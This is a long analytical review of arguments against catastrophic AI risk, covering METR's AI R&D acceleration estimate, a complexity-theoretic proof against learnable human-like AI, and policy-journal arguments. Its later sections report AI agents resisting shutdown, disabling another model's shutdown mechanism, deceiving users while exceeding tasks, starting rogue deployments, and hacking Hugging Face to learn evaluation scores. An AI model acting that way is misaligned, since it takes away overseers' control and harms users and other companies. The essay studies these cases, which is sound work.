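When Thorstad wrote, AI systems were not yet doing much AI research. They now do a good deal of it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how much this has sped up research and development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount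 and AI use.

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The chief evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the difference, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

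A company can progress faster by buying more chips, so a higher speed alone wouldn't show that AI is improving AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at twice its old pace with that help and about 1.2 times without it.

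METR's assessment bears on two of Thorstad's premises. He expects bottlenecks to slow self-improvement, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. He also expects good ideas to become harder to find. That may well be happening at Anthropic, but if so, AI has supplied enough extra research effort to more than offset it. The assessment provides less evidence about physical limits, which could matter later even if they don't yet.

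The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz draws a bolder conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. Thorstad has a good example of why extrapolation is dangerous. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that population will level off at around 11 billion by the end of this century.

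His complaint about Chalmers's example also applies here. Evidence from one year at one company can't show that the acceleration will continue through many rounds. But METR's evidence is far better than an anecdote about Turing, because it comes from measurements of AI systems that already help to design their successors, which is the process in dispute.

The assessment can't establish the value of *k* because the benchmark index has no natural unit. If each point on the index adds the same amount of intelligence, growth before October 2025 was linear, and the faster growth since then is compatible with *k* below 1. If each point multiplies intelligence by the same factor, growth was already exponential and has since become faster still. Better measurement may not come soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for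 METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Outsiders can't fully check the assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and to disclose that it had relied on redacted material. A philosopher citing the assessment against Thorstad, or defending him from it, would have to take part of it on trust.

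### What survives if Thorstad is right

Research can speed up without becoming dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, although it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Thorstad also separates the two questions. His paper criticizes an argument by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky in which AI becomes superintelligent so quickly that one system gains control of the world before anyone can respond. If self-improvement is slow, this argument loses its main support. In *Summary*, written for the Global Priorities Institute, Harris says doubt about the singularity might naturally lead to doubt about existential risk from AI, at least when the concern rests on an argument like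 Bostrom and Yudkowsky's.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't rely on the singularity, and Thorstad commends it for that. He thinks it then has the harder task of explaining how AI could gain overwhelming power while competitors and governments have time to react, how ordinary abilities such as hacking and persuasion could add up to an existential catastrophe, and why people should act now if the danger is distant. The case for acting now looks easier to make than it did in 2024, since AI is already speeding up its own development.

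It is still hard to explain how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes a growing consensus that even firing every nuclear weapon in order to kill everyone would probably fall far short of one. But such a war could kill a large part of humanity, and AI that did comparable damage would be a global catastrophe. His argument makes extinction look less likely, but it does much less to rule out disasters that most people would survive.

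Thorstad doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe or call it negligible, so the paper isn't a dismissal. He is more confident in rejecting the singularity hypothesis, and writes that its falsity "should be uncontroversial". That goes further than his abstract, which calls the hypothesis undersupported, since an undersupported hypothesis may still be true. His case is strong against a thousandfold leap in a few months but much weaker against a few years of rapid self-improvement, and METR's findings have weakened that part of it further.

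## A published proof that human-like AI cannot be learned

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may reach human intelligence, and disputes what happens afterwards. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) goes further and offers a proof that machine learning can't produce such AI in any realistic amount of time. The paper appeared in the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*, and the University of Bristol's record lists it as peer-reviewed, with 24 citations.

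Iris van Rooij is a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her co-authors include computer scientists and a philosopher. They argue against the idea that AGI is inevitable and close, and against psychologists who treat AI systems as models of the mind. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and call such systems "decoys".

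### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI from examples that pair situations with human behaviour. They set the conditions in Ingenia's favour: error-free data, any learning method that exists or ever will, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. The program only has to fit into the available memory.

They write each situation *s* as a string of *n* zeros and ones. Out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours, people might show only some in that situation, and these form the smaller set *B*ₛ. Ingenia's program *A* succeeds if

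Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is how often the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is how often choosing at random would produce such an action, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

This is a very low bar. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human, guessing scores 1%, and a program that scores 2% could pass. Ingenia needs only a small chance of finding such a program. The low bar strengthens the result, since anyone who can't reach 2% can't build a convincing imitation of a person either.

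A small case shows why learning from examples could be hard. Suppose someone decides whether to take an umbrella based on three yes/no facts: whether it is raining, whether it is windy and whether the walk is long. There are 8 possible situations and 256 possible rules for deciding.

| Yes/no facts | Possible situations | Possible rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 |
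| 100 | about 10^30 | a number with about 4 × 10^29 digits |

A learner who has seen the person's choice in five of the eight situations still has eight possible rules left. For each situation the learner hasn't seen, half of those rules give yes and half give no. With 100 facts, a learner who had watched a billion choices a second since the Big Bang would have seen at most about 0.03% of the situations.

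The problem becomes much easier if the learner knows something about the rule. Suppose the person always decides by a single fact, but the learner doesn't know which one or whether it counts for or against the umbrella. With 100 facts, only 200 rules are possible, and a dozen random examples are usually enough to identify the right one.

Ingenia has an advantage of this kind, because a program short enough to fit in memory is guaranteed to exist. If the limit is 1,000 bits, about 7,000 examples make it almost certain that any program that fits them all is right at least 90% of the time. But there are about 10^301 candidate programs to search, so the difficulty in the theorem is more in finding the program than in collecting examples.

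### The proof in steps

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n^2 steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. The class NP contains problems whose answers are easy to check, including many whose answers seem hard to find, such as a huge sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, even one that makes random choices. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on this belief, which nobody has proved.

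They also rely on a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara about a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to work out which is true. Hirahara proved that this is intractable, even though the two cases are very different.

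The proof is a reduction, which means that it turns a method for one problem into a method for another:

1. Suppose a fast learning method could do Ingenia's job.
2. Give it Hirahara's strings as the situations and his labels as the behaviours.
3. Test the program it returns on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best score.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

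The learning method will sometimes return a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, but it cannot do so if no short program beats chance. For example, suppose one in 100 attempts returns a program that is right 51% of the time. Running the method 500 times and testing each program on 200,000 fresh examples then correctly identifies which case holds about 99% of the time.

It would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly. That is a contradiction, so no fast learning method can do Ingenia's job.

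### The assumption that Guerzhoy rejects

The most important criticism came within weeks from the University of Toronto. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to the step that gives Hirahara's strings to Ingenia's method, which was supposed to learn from human behaviour. A method that learns well from people may fail completely on those strings, just as someone who can learn French can't necessarily break a code, and if it does fail, there is no contradiction.

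Van Rooij and colleagues use the symbol 𝒟 for the source of the examples. In the main text it means the situations people meet and what they do in them, but in the proof it can be any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Müller and Cannon found much the same fault in the use of the word "intelligence", though the two meanings of 𝒟 are exact enough for anyone to compare. If 𝒟 can be any such source, the theorem is about learning arbitrary rules, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some rules are too hard to learn.

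Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "ImageNet labels". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which a neural network learned to classify well in 2012. Every step of the proof still goes through, so it would "prove" that learning to classify these photographs is impossible. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is darker or brighter than a medium grey.

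Real behaviour has structure that a learner can exploit. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. The type of network that succeeded on ImageNet has built-in tendencies that suit photographs, and some other design may suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know that such a design exists. He grants that nobody has proved human behaviour learnable, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved it unlearnable either.

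A defender of the proof might answer that human behaviour includes some of the hard cases, because people can carry out any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that learning would be easier if the data included their notes. If the data left out something essential, such as a secret key, the task would be unnatural. Other people couldn't predict the encrypted message either, so a machine that failed to do so would hardly be less human-like.

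Even a repaired theorem would not show how long situations must be before the task becomes impossible in practice, because intractability describes only how the work grows as situations get longer. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that learning may succeed for trivially simple situations, but they say the work required becomes astronomical at human levels of complexity. The latter claim is an empirical estimate that needs measurements to support it.

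The paper is least convincing about existing AI. Its authors write that however much AI improves, it will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". They say it appears to succeed because people haven't tested it critically enough, and they cite studies in which careful tests exposed differences from humans. But their own bar for human-like AI was only slightly better than chance. A chatbot's answer to a request for a soup recipe is far more likely than a random string of letters to be something a person might say. Finding that chatbots differ from people in other ways doesn't show that they fall below that bar.

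### From "not human-like" to "not dangerous"

The theorem is about learning from arbitrary data. Further premises are needed to conclude that engineers cannot build AGI, and still more to conclude that there is no catastrophic risk, because that claim is about what any AI could do to the world.

The theorem rules out AGI only if two assumptions hold. The first, which Guerzhoy disputes, is that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst possible data. The second is that a machine can match people's work only by reproducing their behaviour. But an AI could do an accountant's job well without making an accountant's mistakes or phrasing anything as an accountant would.

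An AI system can be very capable without imitating people. In mathematics, for example, AI systems now create proofs that people had not found. Ingenia's task defines an answer that no human would give as a failure, so a machine that was better than people at everything would not count as human-like. Such a machine also doesn't need to learn only from samples of human behaviour, because it can use a proof checker to test each attempt.

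Finding a proof of a given length is NP-hard in general, yet mathematicians and AI systems find many proofs. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on a blog about the theory of computing, says that AI and other advances now deliver most of the practical benefits that would follow if hard problems were easy, while the codes that protect communications remain unbroken. The theory therefore identifies some things that AI still can't do, but a problem that is intractable in the worst case may have many solvable cases.

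Software is a more worrying example. A program that looks for security flaws can test whether an attack works by trying it, and many of the well-specified tasks on which METR found rapid progress at Anthropic presumably have similarly clear results. Attacking a hospital's computers doesn't require a system that can also reason about why an opponent left a chess game angry, which is one of the paper's examples of general intelligence. The drug-discovery system that generated potential chemical weapons was nothing like a human mind, and Carlsmith's premises don't require AI to work the way people do.

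Van Rooij and colleagues deny that AGI is coming soon, but they don't conclude that AI is safe, and they don't discuss catastrophic risk. The harms they mention, including hidden and badly paid labour and the use of AI for authoritarian ends, come from systems that already exist. Their paper is not a dismissal by the definition used here.

Other writers use limits on AI to argue more directly against fear of it. The investor Keith Adams, who says he first met people worried about superintelligence in 2013 while starting Facebook's AI laboratory, calls their view "AI eschatology". Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, says this view rests on intuitions about "intelligence", a word with no technical definition, and recommends computational complexity as a more reliable guide to what AI can do. Complexity is useful for judging which codes a machine could break,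 but less useful for judging whether it could get a password by deceiving the person who knows it.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is "mathematically impossible" because minds are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. Critics have pointed to rising test scores. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reply in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the tests are flawed, that companies optimize for them, and that models have seen the questions in training. These are real problems with benchmarks, but they don't explain a new proof that a computer has checked. Even a sound argument against general intelligence would not address the dangers of narrower systems.

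Computational hardness can also make AI more dangerous. Many researchers hope to keep AI safe by reverse-engineering neural networks to see how they work. Federico Adolfi, one of van Rooij's co-authors, has posted *Complexity-theoretic limits on ANN reverse-engineering*, which examines that hope, including its promise for user safety. If reverse-engineering a network is intractable in general, people may be unable to check what a powerful system will do. Guerzhoy's caution applies here too, because a worst-case result wouldn't show that any particular network is impossible to reverse-engineer.

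### The exchange since publication

Because van Rooij and colleagues wrote out a definition and a proof, Guerzhoy could point to one symbol and say which of its meanings he rejected. Ng's remark about Mars was too informal for such exact criticism. Guerzhoy makes this point himself in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), an ICML workshop paper, and says that such flaws might otherwise go unnoticed. He lists his criticism as published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, where the original had appeared. The journal's referees had accepted an abstract that says "we formally prove" something the proof doesn't establish, but the journal then published the correction for the same readers.

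In the workshop paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from human origins. If a physical process produced people, and producing anything with their command of language is intractable, then either the standard belief about NP is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a good challenge to the claim, made in van Rooij and colleagues' abstract and conclusion, that creating human-level minds is intractable in general. It doesn't affect their theorem, which is only about learning from samples of behaviour, because evolution had no record of human behaviour to learn from.

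Van Rooij and her coauthors don't seem to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. The nearest thing is a social media post he cites, in which van Rooij suggests it matters that the proof covers only sources a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows a lot of behavior no human would produce, such as strings that break every rule of grammar.

In 2026 van Rooij and Olivia Guest published *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, which Radboud University presented on its website. They repeat that training AI to reach human-level cognition is intractable, and they don't discuss Guerzhoy's objection. In a draft, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way. In the published article, they wrote more cautiously that AI systems "cannot realistically" do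 so in a reliable way across all domains.

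## The popular arguments in policy and ethics journals

People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe are more likely to have read op-eds arguing that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, or that people could simply switch a dangerous machine off. Few base their doubt on a proof about NP-hard problems. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, defended several of the op-ed arguments in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, a reviewed journal. In *Ethics and Information Technology*, also a reviewed journal, Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed and tested three arguments that other people had made in the press.

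### Mueller's three fallacies

Mueller's article, *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, appeared late in 2025. Mueller (2024), in *The Myth of AGI*, a 20-page white paper from which the article grew, had already blamed the fear of extinction on three connected fallacies:

1. Generality: the idea that a machine can have a "general intelligence".
2. Anthropomorphism: the habit of crediting machines with their own goals, desires and wish to survive.
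3. Omnipotence: the assumption that superior calculation would give a machine unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions.

The Internet Governance Project, which Mueller directs, announced the white paper as the first systematic evaluation of the reasoning behind fears of AGI, but earlier work includes the 26 commentaries on Chalmers's argument. The white paper calls existential risk a "myth" that leads governments to regulate all AI as a precaution and to neglect the ordinary risks of particular uses. This dismisses at least the risk of extinction caused by AI acting on its own, so Mueller has come closer than Ng, LeCun or Etzioni to putting a dismissal through formal review.

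He is not a machine learning researcher, and he seems to consider this an advantage. He told Georgia Tech's news service that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". If he is right, that is also a reason to give less weight to the computer scientists who say AI is safe.

His case against generality starts with definitions. Some computer scientists say AGI would match human intelligence and others say it would surpass it, but both definitions depend on what "human intelligence" means. AI can do thousands of calculations in an instant, he says, but that doesn't make it creative or able to solve complex problems. His journal article also cites a 2024 column in *Science* by Mitchell, another skeptic, as support.

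But the case for catastrophic risk can be made without the word "general", as Carlsmith's premises show. The remark about complex problems has also become less plausible, given the mathematics that AI systems now do.

On omnipotence, Mueller points out that a runaway AI would need electricity, infrastructure to maintain itself, and robots or some other physical means of acting. A data center can't provide all that without human help. Physics also limits a machine's size and how much it can compute.

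Mueller's argument is a good answer to anyone who imagines an AI with unlimited power, but a catastrophe requires much less. Dictators have killed millions of people without being physically stronger than anyone else, because other people carried out their orders. An AI that could pay, deceive or blackmail people might not need robots to act for it. Mueller would have to show that AI can't acquire enough power to do enormous damage, which is harder than showing that it can't acquire unlimited power.

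### Whether AI pursues only the goals people give it

Mueller's claim about anthropomorphism is easier to test. He says people always direct or train AI toward a goal, and that when an AI seems to disregard its instructions, the cause is an inconsistency in those instructions. His example is a boat-racing video game in which an AI learned to score more points by circling the course than by winning the race. He calls this a glitch in the reward structure, not autonomy.

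He is right about the boat, but the example also supports his opponents' argument. The boat's designers gave it an objective, and it pursued that objective in a way they didn't want. Stuart Russell's coffee robot has the same problem, and neither machine invents a desire of its own. Anthropomorphism may still make stories about AI takeover more gripping. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, calls this possible but says that anthropomorphism's causal role needs more study.

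A 2025 experiment supports Mueller's account of disobedience. Palisade Research had reported that some AI models sabotage a shutdown to finish a series of maths problems. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model requested its third problem, it also received a message that its next request would shut it down. The team counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately, so even trying to save its results first counted as a failure. Each figure below comes from 1,000 runs.

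| Instructions at the start | Runs in which the model complied |
| --- | --- |
| No mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same priority, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time once the priority was clear. When the shutdown came after the models had finished the maths, all three complied without any special wording. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did.

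Palisade's own clearer instructions had reduced resistance to shutdown without eliminating it, and the Google DeepMind team cautioned that the resistance could return in a modified test. Gemini may also have recognized that nothing was really at stake. In 89% of its failures after an advance warning, it considered whether the shutdown was part of the puzzle.

One reader objected that the experiment had found instrumental convergence, not an alternative to it. On this reading, the model resisted shutdown because it would stop the model from finishing its task, but the model gave more weight to an explicit order. A member of the team replied that this reasoning was tied to one task and was no evidence that models try to preserve themselves in general. The two sides disagree less than it seems. Mueller is right that the test reveals no survival instinct, but Russell's argument doesn't depend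 on one. It is encouraging that a clear order was enough, though the team says users can't be sure their instructions cover every situation.

Later results are mixed. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of a goal. Businesses hardly ever write prompts that do. But Dawn Song, whose team studied whether models protect each other, told Fortune that her team's prompts didn't stress a goal's importance either. Gemini 3 Flash still sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a good history. Inconsistent instructions seem a poor explanation for that. Training on human writing, which is full of loyalty to friends, might be a better one. Mueller's phrase "directed or trained" covers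 both instructions and training, but developers who train a model don't choose everything it learns.

Anthropic reported four more kinds of failure in 2026, including models that covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud, but these also came from simulations. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more useful here because it excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR found 18 while testing what models can do and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR believes most of the public cases happened in real use.

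In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive. Inconsistent instructions don't easily explain why an agent would hide what it did, though they might lead it to do too much. METR picked the 18 cases from its own tests because they seemed the most interesting, and it relied mostly on what companies had made public for the others. The list therefore can't show how often this happens. Twenty-one of the public cases come from Anthropic's reports on its models, which may mean only that Anthropic publishes more.

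### Whether developers can correct it

Mueller also says that if a machine does something wrong, computer scientists "can reprogram it to fix the problem". OpenAI did roughly that after 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. The faulty version had already reached the public, but OpenAI had an earlier one to return to, and nothing suggests that the model tried to prevent the change.

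METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines a harder case, in which AI agents run without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" of this kind, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. In the 44 incidents, too, no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

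On the whole, these findings support Mueller's argument for early 2026. But his argument is also meant to cover future AI, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR also admits that companies could leave the exercise without anyone knowing, and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 700 agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how an evaluation would score them. This resembles the boat circling for points, except that the boat stayed inside its game. The agents affected another company without using robots,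 and before anyone corrected them.

METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents, which could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, one question is whether a developer's planned fix would reliably address the cause. Reprogramming a model is easier than identifying which part of its training made it misbehave.

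Mueller would prefer existing institutions to regulate each use of AI separately. For example, copyright law can deal with scraped data, and the US Food and Drug Administration with AI in medicine. This makes sense for hospitals, but it is less clear who would be responsible for agents that an AI company uses internally, before anyone has bought them.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Mueller's article in a journal, so he has not yet answered several obvious objections to it, including the one about his own boat example.

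### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues took statements from editorials, interviews and blogs, turned them into numbered premises and asked whether the premises were true and supported the conclusion. Their paper went online in November 2025 and appeared in the journal's March 2026 issue. The published abstract repeats an error from the January 2025 preprint, giving the first name of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as "Dennis".

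They drew the Distraction Argument from a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, a blog post by David Thorstad, and remarks by Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner, among others. Its first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies turn public discussion toward future risks.
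- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today. The conclusion is that the discussion does distract from those harms.

To assess the argument that talk of existential risk is a distraction, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each alleged effect exists, whether such talk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down risks. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention to one risk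 always reduces attention to others. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, although they allow that there may be some trade-offs.

They are right to ask for evidence of cause and effect, but they offer little for their own alternatives. They suggest ChatGPT as a plausible explanation without testing it, and their example of Newsom covers only one politician. Their claim that attention to present harms has held up relies heavily on a blog post about measures such as Google searches and funding.

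The reconstruction is also harder to defend than it needs to be, because its first premise includes all four effects. A critic might believe only that companies talk about the future to avoid questions about the present, which could be true even if investment rose for some other reason.

Skeptics disagree about whether the distraction of AGI leads to more regulation or less. Mueller thinks the myth of AGI causes too much regulation. In an opinion piece that shares the title of Mueller's white paper, *The Myth of AGI*, Alex Hanna says that promises of AGI helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban on US state AI laws. Both effects may occur, but neither writer has measured which is larger.

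Even a sound version of the distraction argument would not establish how large the risk is, and it did not when Ng cited it in 2023. Another journal article, *Big bang, low bar*, also discusses the *Nature* editorial and reports that a *Washington Post* piece called the danger "purely hypothetical". As here, the charge of distraction often comes with a low estimate of the risk.

### Three experiments on distraction

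Researchers can directly test the claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did so in three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in *PNAS* as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

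Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. The participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

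The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. An adjusted P value estimates how easily chance could produce such a difference, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
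| AI can cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm is likely | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but in the first experiment they rose. The only drop came in the second experiment, where people thought immediate harms would matter less, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't recur in the third experiment, which was larger but had no British participants. In every group of the third experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

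This is much better evidence than either the *Nature* editorial or its critics had offered. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, repeated the main tests and published their data. With that many hypotheses, though, a few odd results are to be expected. The title of their paper is also firmer than their finding of no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes put it more carefully to the University of Zurich, where both work, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

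Participants saw only five headlines, which raised belief in existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was no longer clear on a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment. Months of alarming news might have a larger effect. The ratings also didn't make participants choose between the risks. Someone can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee has to divide its time between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which would force a choice, but their published test of distraction uses the separate ratings.

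*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* sensibly concludes that the experiments are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leave open its effect on funding, expertise and regulation. Critics concerned with institutions have evidence about funding. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, and mentions similar grants from OpenAI and a British project with international backers. These are large commitments, but the figures don't show what the funders would otherwise have paid for. If the money would have gone to malaria nets, research on biased algorithms lost no funding. Settling the question would require following particular funders or regulators to see whether they cut their work on present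 harms as they took up extinction.

### The Argument from Human Frailty

The second argument that Swoboda and colleagues test says that people are the real danger. They found versions of it in press comments by scientists and in an interview with experts at the RAND research institute. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, for instance, blamed many of the risks on the "natural stupidity of believing the hype". By "frailty" they mean any ordinary human limitation, including ignorance, carelessness and malice. They set the argument out like this:

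1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty contributes.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in that way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about AGI, superintelligence or AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to do so.

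Swoboda and colleagues think the first premise is either doubtful or empty. Researchers working separately might each publish harmless work that becomes dangerous when combined. If failing to foresee the combination counts as human frailty, then so does any harm from any technology, and the premise gives no guidance. METR's incidents raise the same difficulty, because an agent deceiving its user doesn't look like human weakness unless trusting the agent was the weakness.

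The argument depends mostly on its fifth premise, which they find unconvincing. To know which human mistakes could be disastrous, someone has to study the disasters. Human error contributes to most car crashes too, but that is no reason to stop fitting airbags. They add that people may not be able to overcome their limitations well enough. Hinton and LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which gives reason to doubt human foresight.

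The paper concludes that the argument contains an important truth, since better training, design and regulation would reduce many serious risks. It rejects only the claim that this makes research on extreme scenarios unnecessary. That seems right, but a skeptic could still argue that money would do more good if governments spent it first on reducing ordinary carelessness. That dispute would be about costs, and neither the newspapers nor the paper gives figures for them.

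### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

The third argument is that even if superintelligence arrived and had bad goals, people would have many chances to stop it. Steven Pinker's advice about a "Doomsday Computer" was not to build one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk, mainly from misuse. The fullest version of the argument is the *Noema* essay by Richards and his co-authors.

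Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with three premises. The first is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints. The second is that these checkpoints include people deciding to build it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction and failing to shut it down. The third is that each checkpoint gives people an opportunity to intervene. The conclusion is that people can prevent the threat by making good decisions along the way.

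They doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate people with fake messages, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They consider the decision whether to build it a more promising checkpoint. But developers would have to recognise that a system was about to become dangerous, which is difficult when new abilities appear unexpectedly, and competitors would have to agree to stop. No leading AI lab joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

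Mueller would probably say that the first half of this reply commits the fallacy of omnipotence he describes. Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, then infer that it could get past nearly any obstacle. The definition makes that likely, but it doesn't establish that such a system is possible or how soon it could escape control. METR's findings are more informative about systems between today's and a superintelligence. In early 2026, the late checkpoints still worked because agents couldn't make a rogue deployment robust, but a few months later agents attacked another company before anyone stopped them.

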